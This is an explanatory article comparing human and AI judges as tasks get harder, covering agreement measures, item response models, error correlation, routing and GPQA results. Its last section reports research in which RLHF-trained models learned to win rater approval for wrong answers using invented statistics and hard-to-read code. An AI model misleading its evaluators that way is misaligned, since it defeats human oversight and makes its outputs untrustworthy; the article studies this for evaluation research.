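# Human and AI judges on tasks of rising difficulty

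## How human and AI judges are compared

In AI research, a judge is a person or an AI model that decides whether an answer is correct, safe, or better than another answer. Developers of language models need enormous numbers of these verdicts. They used to pay people for nearly all of them, but now get many from other language models, which are cheaper and faster. Both kinds of judge make mistakes, and both are likely to make more as answers get harder to check. How much a human verdict still adds to an AI one depends on how fast each kind of judge becomes less accurate and whether they make mistakes on the same answers.

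In training, a judge picks the better of two responses, and the developer uses that choice, called a preference label, to adjust the model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes pipelines in which several language models supply these labels and the developer keeps an example only when enough of them agree. A judge's mistakes in training can end up in the model itself, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) points out. In evaluation, a judge grades a model's answers to a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, used a language model as grader, compared 300 of its verdicts with human labels and found that 92.67% matched. In safety review, the judge reads what an AI system wrote or did and decides whether it was deceptive, biased or dangerous, and a mistake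 can let a harmful action through.

### Raters, reference labels and majority votes

A lay rater, or crowdworker, is a paid human judge without training in the subject, usually recruited online. An expert rater is a human judge with professional or advanced academic training in the subject. An AI judge is a language model prompted with the task and the criteria.

To score a human or AI judge, a researcher needs a reference label, the verdict that counts as true. It may come from an answer key or from experts who have agreed on one answer. Such labels are expensive and often unavailable, so researchers commonly use the pooled answers of several ordinary raters instead (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*). Pooling causes problems when the raters really disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term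 "ground-truth illusion" for treating a median of conflicting opinions as the one correct verdict.

The simplest way to pool judgments is a majority vote, which tends to raise accuracy on items that most raters get right and lower it on items that most get wrong. Suppose three raters make independent yes-or-no judgments and each is right 60% of the time. Their majority is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of seven such raters about 71%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right about 35% of the time. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), majority votes by lay raters reached 69.4% accuracy on a set of factual questions, where individuals averaged 58.5%. On SHADE-Arena, a test of spotting sabotage by AI agents, the majority scored 42.2% and individuals 43.8%, though with 64 items that difference is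 equivalent to one item.

A panel of raters can therefore look more skilled just because it is larger. Shi and colleagues found that one of their groups had 7.26 responses per question, while the others had about 3.15. The extra votes made that group look more accurate, which reversed the apparent effect of giving raters AI help until the researchers removed the extra responses.

### Accuracy and agreement

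Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the reference label, and agreement is the share that match another judge's verdicts. People often cite agreement as if it were accuracy.

Human and AI judges can agree on an answer and both be wrong. For example, 19 whole numbers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, those from −14 to 4. Suppose a model works out that range correctly but miscounts and answers 20. A human rater follows the algebra, finds it sound and accepts the answer. An AI judge makes the same miscount and accepts it too. On this item, agreement is 100% and accuracy is zero. The human rater is hypothetical, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) recorded a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 accepted the answer 20 and rejected a rival's correct 19. GPT-4 answered 19 when given the question by itself.

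Shared errors of this kind are common among AI judges. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies on 400 pairs of responses with known reference labels. Each was 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A standard formula gives the effective number of judges as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 1.4. This number measures lost information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which was 93.3% for these three judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss for a larger panel. Its nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, and their majority vote did not meaningfully beat the best single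 judge. A unanimous verdict from AI judges is therefore some evidence that the verdict is correct, but much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

Agreement also needs a correction for luck. Two judges who each accept 90% of answers, without reading any of them, will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses to compare AI judges with people, takes this out:

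$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often the two judges actually agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree through luck alone. If the two judges in the example agreed 88% of the time, kappa would be 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that can be used with more than two judges.

The same AI judge can look well validated or worthless depending on which people it is compared with. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had one AI judge score 1,600 summaries of news articles, each also rated by three experts and five lay raters. The AI's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the lay raters' average. Each lay rater's scores correlated above 0.61 with the average of the other four, so the lay raters were consistently judging something other than what the experts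 rated. Narayanan does not claim to know which panel was right, and the experts had the advantage of seeing each other's first-round scores.

### The MT-Bench result

The best-known early case for AI judges rested on their agreement with human raters. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions covering general chatbot use, including writing, role-play, reasoning, maths, coding and general knowledge. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 human raters compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of votes, while the raters agreed with one another on 81%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong AI judge could match human preferences about as well as people match each other, at a fraction of the cost.

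Those percentages cover only comparisons in which neither side called a tie and GPT-4 gave the same verdict when the two answers swapped places. With all votes included, first-turn agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, against 33% for random voting. The exclusions removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, mostly close calls. Even among the votes kept, agreement ranged from 70% when the two models were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was far better. For human raters' votes on the same benchmark, *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a raw agreement of 0.83 but a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, well below the alpha of 0.8 that researchers usually require.

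GPT-4's lead over the human raters comes partly from how agreement is counted. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is a third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Any judge that tends to side with the majority will outscore the people who make up that majority. A fairer test scores each human rater against the pooled verdict of the others, as it does the AI. When He and colleagues ran this test on three software-engineering tasks, such as rating summaries of code, the AI judges that earlier studies had rated best scored below the human baseline overall. Three much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, mostly did too.

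None of this makes the 2023 result wrong about general chat, where the aim is to predict what people prefer and agreement is a reasonable target. But it is weak evidence about how well GPT-4 judges answers that are true or false. In the same study, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials on maths questions. The human ratings have weaknesses too. Zheng and colleagues called their raters experts because most were graduate students, a looser standard than training in the subject of each question. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning, and in 34% of those cases the rater was willing to switch. Without reference labels, nobody can tell how many of those switches would have corrected a mistake and how many would have introduced one.

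### What counts as a hard item

Researchers measure difficulty in at least four ways.

The most direct measure of an item's difficulty is the share of people who solve it. This requires many attempts per item, and the result depends on who attempts it. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, addresses this dependence by estimating an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each item. In its simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)})$, where $\theta$ is ability and $\beta$ is difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. The test-takers can also be language models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula to the results of thousands of models to estimate how hard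 each item is for models.

Rater disagreement is easier to use as a measure of difficulty because it needs no answer key, but it lumps hard questions together with matters of taste and misses every item on which the raters make the same mistake. Selecting items because certain raters disagreed also guarantees that those raters will look bad in the comparison. He et al. found that on code summaries where human raters disagreed, GPT-4-turbo matched the pooled rating far better than the raters matched each other. When they put a held-out human in the AI's place, that person showed a lead of similar size, so the AI's lead was not evidence that AI judges are better on contested items.

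Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it how sure it is, or by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answer stays the same. Xu and colleagues computed both measures from 20 responses per item. Low-confidence items are natural candidates for human review, but a ranking by confidence will make an item look easy if the model is confidently wrong about it.

Finally, difficulty can be defined by the expertise a question requires, based on the school grade at which it belongs, an expert's rating of it, or the qualification a person needs to answer it. This is convenient because it is available before anyone has attempted the question, but it predicts difficulty rather than measuring it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) makes the same distinction for AI, between the difficulty a model predicts for a question and the difficulty the model has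 answering it.

These measures can rank the same items differently. A question about a rare drug interaction requires an expert, and most lay raters get it wrong, but a model may answer it confidently. A question about a popular misconception requires no special training and produces little disagreement, because nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer. Raters comparing two equally good poems will disagree, however expert they are. Kordi and colleagues found that most human-based measures have little or no correlation with difficulty for models. A claim that people help most on "moderately hard" items can therefore be true under one measure and false under another.

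### Correction opportunity, correction risk and the perfect router

Accuracy alone does not tell a developer whether to keep people involved. Two judges who are each right on 70 of 100 items may fail on the same 30, in which case neither can correct the other, or on different ones, in which case between them they get every item right or nearly so. What matters is how their errors line up. Suppose a human and an AI judge the same 100 items, with this result:

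| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 55 | 12 | 67 |
| Human wrong | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The correction opportunity is the share of items on which the human is right and the AI is wrong, here 12%. The correction risk is the share on which the human is wrong and the AI is right, here 18%. The net human advantage is the opportunity minus the risk, −6 percentage points, which equals human accuracy minus AI accuracy (67% − 73%). Replacing the AI with the human on every item would correct 12% of the verdicts and introduce errors in 18%.

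Routing means deciding item by item whose verdict to use. A perfect router is a hypothetical rule that picks the right verdict whenever at least one judge is right. It fails only on the 15 items that both judges get wrong, so it scores 85%. Its gain over the better single judge always equals the smaller of opportunity and risk, which is 12 points here.

Practical rules for choosing which items to send to the human achieve part of the possible gain. Suppose the AI reports low confidence on 40 of the 100 items, and those 40 contain 10 of the 12 possible corrections but only 3 of the 18 possible losses. Sending only these to the human yields 73 + 10 − 3 = 80%. The human's net advantage is (10 − 3)/40, or +17.5 points, on the low-confidence items and (2 − 15)/60, or about −22 points, on the other 60, although it is −6 points overall.

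The perfect router sets a generous upper limit because it counts verdicts that are right by luck. If the 100 verdicts are yes-or-no, a coin toss would be right on about half of the AI's 27 errors, giving an opportunity of 13.5%, more than the human in the table offers. No usable rule could tell the lucky tosses from the others. Opportunity therefore means little without the risk and some evidence that a router can find the right items.

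Shi and colleagues measured these quantities on 3,957 safety-related items, taking the most common answer of three lay raters as the human verdict. The human panels were right on 62.5% of items and the AI, a Claude Sonnet model, on 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so the net human advantage was −2.8 points. A perfect router would have been right on 78.0%.

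## Why the value of human judgment could rise and then fall with difficulty

A single figure for the net human advantage, such as the −2.8 points that Shi and colleagues found, averages over easy and hard items, so people may be ahead in one range of difficulty even if they are behind overall. We would expect that range to lie in the middle, because both judges are right on easy items and wrong on very hard ones, which leaves little room for either to do better. Calculations based on item response theory do show the human advantage rising and then falling with difficulty, but under some assumptions it falls and then rises instead, and people are furthest behind in the middle.

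### The item response model

The simplest item response formula uses only ability and difficulty. A comparison of judges also needs a slope:

$$p = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a judge's verdict is correct, $\theta$ is the judge's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is the slope. When $b$ equals $\theta$, the judge is right half the time, whatever the slope. On an item one unit harder, a judge with a slope of 0.5 is right 38% of the time, while a judge with a slope of 2 is right only 12% of the time. On an item one unit easier, the figures are 62% and 88%. A judge with a steep slope is reliable up to a certain difficulty and then fails abruptly.

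The scale has no natural zero, so researchers fix one by convention, such as by setting the average ability to zero. People and AI models can share the scale. *AUDITA* (2026), a test of answering questions about audio, treats each AI model or group of people as a respondent with its own ability. Two models with equal accuracy can still receive different abilities if they fail on items with different slopes, as *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, points out.

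In educational testing, each item usually has its own slope. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to the responses of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, and found that slopes varied roughly tenfold between items of the same benchmark. Comparing two judges on the same items requires a slope for each judge instead. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this kind to AI judges that rate on a scale, with a separate slope for each version of a judge's prompt.

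Yes-or-no verdicts need one more term, because a judge with no idea of the answer is still right about half the time. With a guessing floor $c$, the formula becomes:

$$p = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

One interpretation, from Peh, Dodgson and colleagues' *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), is that the judge knows the answer with probability $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$ and otherwise guesses, succeeding with probability $c$. If two judges both have $c = 0.5$, the gap between their success rates at any difficulty is half what it would be with $c = 0$. Guessing also adds noise. Peh and colleagues show that when the items' difficulty matches the judge's ability, a test with $c = 0.5$ needs three times as many items to measure that ability as well as a test with $c = 0$.

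An AI judge's floor is harder to interpret. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) warns that a language model's floor may reflect memorised answers or habits of answering rather than random guesses. In that study, the formula with a floor worked better than the one without on one benchmark and gave mixed results on the others. The calculations below leave the floor out at first.

### Three cases

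The table shows human accuracy minus AI accuracy at six levels of difficulty, under three sets of assumptions.

| Difficulty $b$ | Human abler: θ = 1, AI θ = 0, both slopes 1 | AI abler: human θ = 1, AI θ = 2, both slopes 1 | Equal ability: both θ = 1, human slope 0.5, AI slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| −1 | +0.15 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.24 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| 2 | +0.15 | −0.23 | +0.26 |
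| 4 | +0.03 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.08 |

When the human is more able than the AI, the human's lead follows the inverted U as difficulty rises. At $b = -3$, the human is right 98% of the time and the AI 95%. The lead reaches its peak of 0.24 at $b = 0.5$, halfway between the two abilities, where the figures are 62% and 38%. At $b = 4$, they are 5% and 2%. The height of the peak depends on the gap in ability, and a gap of two units would raise it to 0.46.

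The human's lead in accuracy rises and then falls only because accuracy cannot go above 100% or below zero. The human's odds of being right are about 2.7 times the AI's at every difficulty, so by that measure the human's advantage is constant. A small lead in accuracy on easy tasks can also matter a great deal. At $b = -3$, the AI makes 2.6 times as many errors as the human, which is serious if each error lets an act of sabotage through.

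If the AI's ability rises to 2 while the human's stays at 1, the curve turns upside down, and the human is furthest behind, by 0.24, at $b = 1.5$. Replacing the AI's verdicts with human ones would then do the most harm on items of medium difficulty. As long as the slopes are equal, the curve never crosses zero, so the judge with the higher ability does better at every difficulty.

The AI can lead on some items and the human on others only if their slopes differ. With equal abilities, a human slope of 0.5 and an AI slope of 2, the AI leads on items easier than $b = 1$ and the human on harder ones. The human's lead in the probability of being right is 0.26 at $b = 2$, peaks at 0.27 near $b = 2.4$ and falls to 0.08 at $b = 6$. It is largest on items that both judges usually get wrong. At $b = 2$ the human is right only 38% of the time and the AI 12%, so even here the human verdict is unreliable.

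People's accuracy does not necessarily fall more slowly than AI judges' as tasks get harder, but AI judges do seem to differ from one another in how fast theirs falls. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 language models grade students' answers to science questions. Even models with similar overall scores differed in how sharply their accuracy fell on harder answers. Models whose accuracy fell steeply on one set of answers tended to show a steep fall on a second set (correlation 0.84). The study had no human graders, and it estimated difficulty from the same models' errors, which makes some decline inevitable. The closest parallel with human judges comes from fact-checking, where Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that combining human and AI ratings according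 to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone.

A lead that comes from a flatter slope also shrinks and moves toward harder items as the AI improves. If the AI's ability rises from 1 to 3 and its slope stays at 2, the human leads only on items harder than about $b = 3.7$, where the human is right at most 21% of the time. The largest remaining lead is 10 percentage points.

A shared guessing floor of 0.5 would halve every number in the table without changing the shapes. If the floors are unequal, the human lead need not fade at all. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 lay people and four AI models whether photographs of things like damaged goods were real or AI-generated. On images from one of the two most convincing generators, people were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. The AI models called nearly all of these images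 real and detected only 5.9% of them. People led by 43 points because the AI models defaulted to "real", not because people could spot the fakes.

### Corrections without a lead

People can be useful even where they have no lead. Suppose that both judges have accuracy $p$ at a given difficulty and that their errors are independent. The chance that the human is right and the AI wrong is then

$$p(1-p)$$

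This is the correction opportunity. The correction risk is the same, so the net human advantage is zero. When both judges are right 90% of the time, the opportunity is 9%. It peaks at 25% when both are right half the time and falls back to 9% when both are right 10% of the time. People can therefore supply the most corrections at middling difficulty without being better than the AI at any difficulty. At $p = 0.5$, a perfect router would raise accuracy from 50% to 75%, while giving every item to the human would gain nothing.

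If human and AI errors are independent, the share of items that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong is human accuracy times the AI's error rate, so even a much weaker human judge may add a good deal. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared AI models with senior experts on 89 items that tested judgment of social-science research. The experts' majority verdict was right on 42% of items and the AI on 63%. With independent errors, the experts would be right and the AI wrong on about 14 items, and the actual number was 13. The study presents this as an upper bound found in hindsight and offers no rule for identifying those 13 items.

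On yes-or-no tasks, guessing keeps each judge's accuracy from falling below one half. The share of items where the human is right and the AI is wrong, $p(1-p)$, therefore climbs toward 25% as items get harder and does not fall. On the hardest items, however, most of these corrections are lucky guesses. Let $k$ be the chance that a judge knows the answer. The human knows the answer and the AI guesses wrong on a share $k(1-k)/2$ of items, while the human guesses right and the AI guesses wrong on a share $(1-k)^2/4$. As items get harder, corrections from knowledge peak at 12.5%, when each judge knows half the answers, and then fall to zero, while lucky corrections keep growing. A researcher who plots only $p(1-p)$ against difficulty could easily miss the decline in corrections from knowledge.

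### Why confidence may not find the corrections

When two judges disagree, a router has to determine which one is right, and the obvious signal is confidence. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this signal can fail even when it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that exactly 80% of verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct, and so on for every level. Any fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict will in some situations be less accurate than the worse judge, unless it in effect always follows the same one. The one exception is that a rule can safely follow a judge who is completely certain, since a calibrated judge who is certain is never wrong.

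Following the more confident of two judges can produce more errors than using either judge alone, even when both are calibrated. Suppose two judges each give verdicts on the same 100 items. Each is 80% confident on 50 items and gets 10 of them wrong, and is 60% confident on the other 50 and gets 20 wrong. Both are calibrated, and each makes 30 errors in total. The 20 low-confidence errors fall on the same items for both judges, while each judge's 10 high-confidence errors fall on items where the other is 60% confident and right. A router that follows the more confident judge makes the 20 shared errors plus both sets of 10 high-confidence errors, or 40 in total. A perfect router would make only the 20 shared errors.

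The theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. Peng and colleagues find that other methods of combining judgments can succeed if the judges' errors are independent or if it is known how the errors are related. Developers can rarely assume that people and AI err independently. They can learn how the errors are related from a sample of items that have reference labels and verdicts from both judges, but that relationship may not hold for new kinds of items.

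### Correlated errors

The formula $p(1-p)$ is generous because it assumes independence. If the errors of two equally accurate judges have a correlation of $\varphi$, the opportunity becomes

$$p(1-p)(1-\varphi)$$

A correlation of 0.4 between human and AI errors lowers the peak opportunity from 25% to 15%, and a correlation of 1 reduces it to zero. Shi and colleagues derive a formula for unequal accuracies that subtracts the covariance of the errors from both the opportunity and the risk, so the net human advantage stays the same. On their safety items, the opportunity was 12.7%, compared with the 21.7% that independent errors would have given.

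An AI model's errors still overlap less with people's errors than with another AI model's. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between human panels and an AI model, compared with 0.60 between two AI models. Tan and colleagues found that, on their photographs, people's errors were largely uncorrelated with those of the four AI models, whose errors were strongly correlated with one another.

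A mix of easy and hard items can by itself produce a correlation of about 0.4 between human and AI errors, so a correlation of that size does not show that people and AI share misconceptions. Suppose that both judges are right on 90% of the items in an easy half and 30% in a hard half, with independent errors within each half. Each judge is then right on 60% of all the items. If their errors were independent across all the items, the opportunity would be 24%, but it is actually 15%, and the correlation between errors is 0.375. Within each half, $p(1-p)$ gives the exact opportunity. To find out whether judges share misconceptions, researchers have to measure the correlation among items of similar difficulty.

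AI models do share misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several of its 15 models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine AI judges failed on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among more accurate models.

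If the hardest items also have the most tempting wrong answers, and people and AI choose the same ones, then $\varphi$ rises with difficulty. Corrections would then peak at a lower level and on easier items than $p(1-p)$ predicts.

### Assumptions behind the curve

All of these cases make the strong assumption that each item is equally difficult for both judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak relation between which summaries people had trouble rating and which ones AI models did. Suppose that both judges have ability 1 and slope 1, and that an item has difficulty 0 for people and 3 for the AI. The human is right 73% of the time and the AI 12%. The human's lead is 0.61, far above any peak in the table, and it depends more on the kind of item than on its overall difficulty.

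The cases also treat abilities as fixed, but AI models change with every release, and people judge differently once they see AI output. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. An item response model with two abilities per person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted the answers clearly better than a model with one. The highest correlation they estimated between the two abilities was 0.64. They also analysed experiments in which people saw an AI's advice and explanation but could not question the AI. In those experiments, people with advice did worse than people alone on every item the AI got wrong, and they achieved only 21–38% of the gain available from always choosing the right source. A rater's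 curve without AI is therefore a poor guide to the same rater's value with AI assistance.

Finally, the model assumes that nobody is optimizing against the judge. Training that rewards a system for winning a judge's approval favours the wrong answers that judge tends to accept. The judge's accuracy on those answers can then fall below the 50% guessing floor, and an item's difficulty depends on how strongly training has pushed the system to persuade.

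The inverted U is best treated as a prediction to test. A difference in ability alone can produce one, so finding it would prove less than it might seem to. Comparing the judges' log-odds of being correct is more informative. The gap between them is the same at every difficulty if both judges' log-odds fall at the same rate as tasks get harder; otherwise it changes steadily and crosses zero, even while the lead in accuracy is fading. For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers would have to remove the effect of guessing first.

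A fair test needs items that range from easy to nearly impossible, and a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the verdicts being compared. It also needs many items, because on a yes-or-no task the peak lead of 0.24 in the first case shrinks to 0.12, which is only about two standard errors with 100 items at that difficulty. The prediction fails if the human lead is largest on easy items, or if it keeps growing on items that hardly anyone can judge.

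## Human raters on hard exam questions and persuasive wrong answers

Any test of how human judgment changes with difficulty needs some items that hardly anyone outside a field can judge. GPQA, a science exam from 2023, has many of them. According to *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research*, specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. The name stands for "graduate-level Google-proof Q&A", where "Google-proof" means that a web search should not be enough to find the answer.

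### A ceiling set by expertise

To validate the exam, Rein, Hou and colleagues at New York University and Anthropic had experts and non-experts attempt it. labindex, an online index of AI benchmarks, lists the results. Experts in a question's own field were right 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes found later. Skilled people from outside the field, with unrestricted web access, were right 34% of the time. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

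Most of the outsiders' correct answers were probably guesses. If people either know the answer or guess among four options, an accuracy of 34% means the outsiders knew 12% of the answers, and 65% means the experts knew 53%. If the outsiders could rule out an option or two before guessing, they knew even fewer.

A second look might have raised the experts' accuracy from 65% to 74%, since the difference came from slips. The remaining 26% of questions were either beyond these experts' knowledge or faulty. Experts are nearly twice as accurate as outsiders, but a developer who needs verdicts that are right 90% of the time could not get them from one expert either.

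The exam measured how well people answer questions, which is not quite the same as how well they judge someone else's answers. A judge who sees a worked solution may spot a mistake without being able to solve the problem. But a judge can also abandon a correct hunch after reading a fluent wrong solution.

AI models have since outscored human experts, who scored 81.3% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% on its *GPQA Diamond* page, dated September 1, 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new releases, and the research institute Epoch AI calls it "clearly saturated". labindex cites an estimate that 5–10% of the questions are invalid, which would put the highest meaningful score at about 95%.

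At these scores, an expert has few AI errors to correct. The correction opportunity, the share of questions where the AI is wrong and the expert is right, cannot exceed the AI's error rate of about 4.6%, and some of those errors are probably mistakes in the answer key. The correction risk, the share where the AI is right and the expert is wrong, is at least 14%, the difference between their accuracies. The comparison is far worse for outsiders.

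### Training a model to win approval

Unlike GPQA's outsiders, who lacked knowledge, the raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) mostly lacked time. They judged answers from a model trained to please people like them, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people first rate a model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and training then adjusts the first model until its outputs score well. Developers want correct answers, but the training rewards answers that a person would probably accept.

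The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). Panels of three to five people with no time limit had decided the correct answers. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and had Llama-2-7B, a small model, choose one and argue for it. They trained the model in two separate runs, using a task-specific reward model trained on human verdicts on similar arguments in one, and a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots, in the other.

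The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, but the model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest. This reward approximated human judgment fairly well. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between human raters and 0.49 between actual correctness and human verdicts.

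People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. On QuALITY, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. On APPS, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had dropped careless raters after a trial round. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, $3 instead of $1.50 on QuALITY and up to $9 on APPS.

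| | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Rise in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 |
| APPS | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed in any of these runs. The paper highlights increases of 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, which are percentage-point rises in the false positive rate. With the task-specific reward, raters judged only 41.5% of the QuALITY answers correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

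Lack of effort does not explain the decline. Raters used their full three minutes on QuALITY before and after RLHF. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before RLHF) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the run, so a few gullible people were not responsible either. On QuALITY, raters also became more likely to accept a wrong answer with full confidence.

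### Why the surviving errors are harder to see

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, can rise without a model becoming more misleading. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are correct, 30 contain errors that raters catch and 20 contain errors that raters miss. The false positive rate is 20/50, or 40%. Training discourages only the 30 errors that raters catch, because raters approve of everything else. If it turns 15 of them into correct answers, 35 errors remain and raters still miss 20, so the rate rises to 57% even though the model has improved. If training instead turns those 15 into errors that raters miss, the model is no more accurate, and raters accept 35 of its 50 errors, or 70%.

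Wen and colleagues ruled out the harmless explanation by calculating the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the example, correcting 15 answers would leave that rate unchanged, while disguising 15 errors would raise it from 40% to 70%. The comparison is stricter on QuALITY because each question has only two options. A model that is wrong both times must have chosen the same wrong option, so only its argument can have changed the raters' minds.

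Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. On APPS, the model wrote tangled programs after RLHF, so raters relied on a few tests of their own. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but was clear enough for raters to find the error.

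The training used none of these raters' verdicts. The model had learned to satisfy a reward model or a pair of easy tests, and what it learned also helped it persuade people. Keeping some raters out of training is therefore not enough to protect their judgment if they share the weaknesses of whatever scored the model's answers during training.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the true reward, which was given only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Since the optimization method was the same, this suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the larger increase.

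### Objections and a partial replication

QuALITY raters had three minutes to read a passage and judge an argument about it, though most adults would need about a quarter of an hour just to read a passage that long. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, not far from guessing. The APPS time limit was less strict, but there were only ten raters, and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare raters of different ability. The models were also small and are now old, and a stronger model can more often get approval by giving correct answers.

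The training itself had a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for QuALITY never saw the passage, so they could not check an answer. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage. When the researchers had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, it judged 86–88% of the shortened ones too short to determine the answer. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could learn to write answers that sounded right.

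Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to the newer Llama 3.1, supplied full passages and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text.

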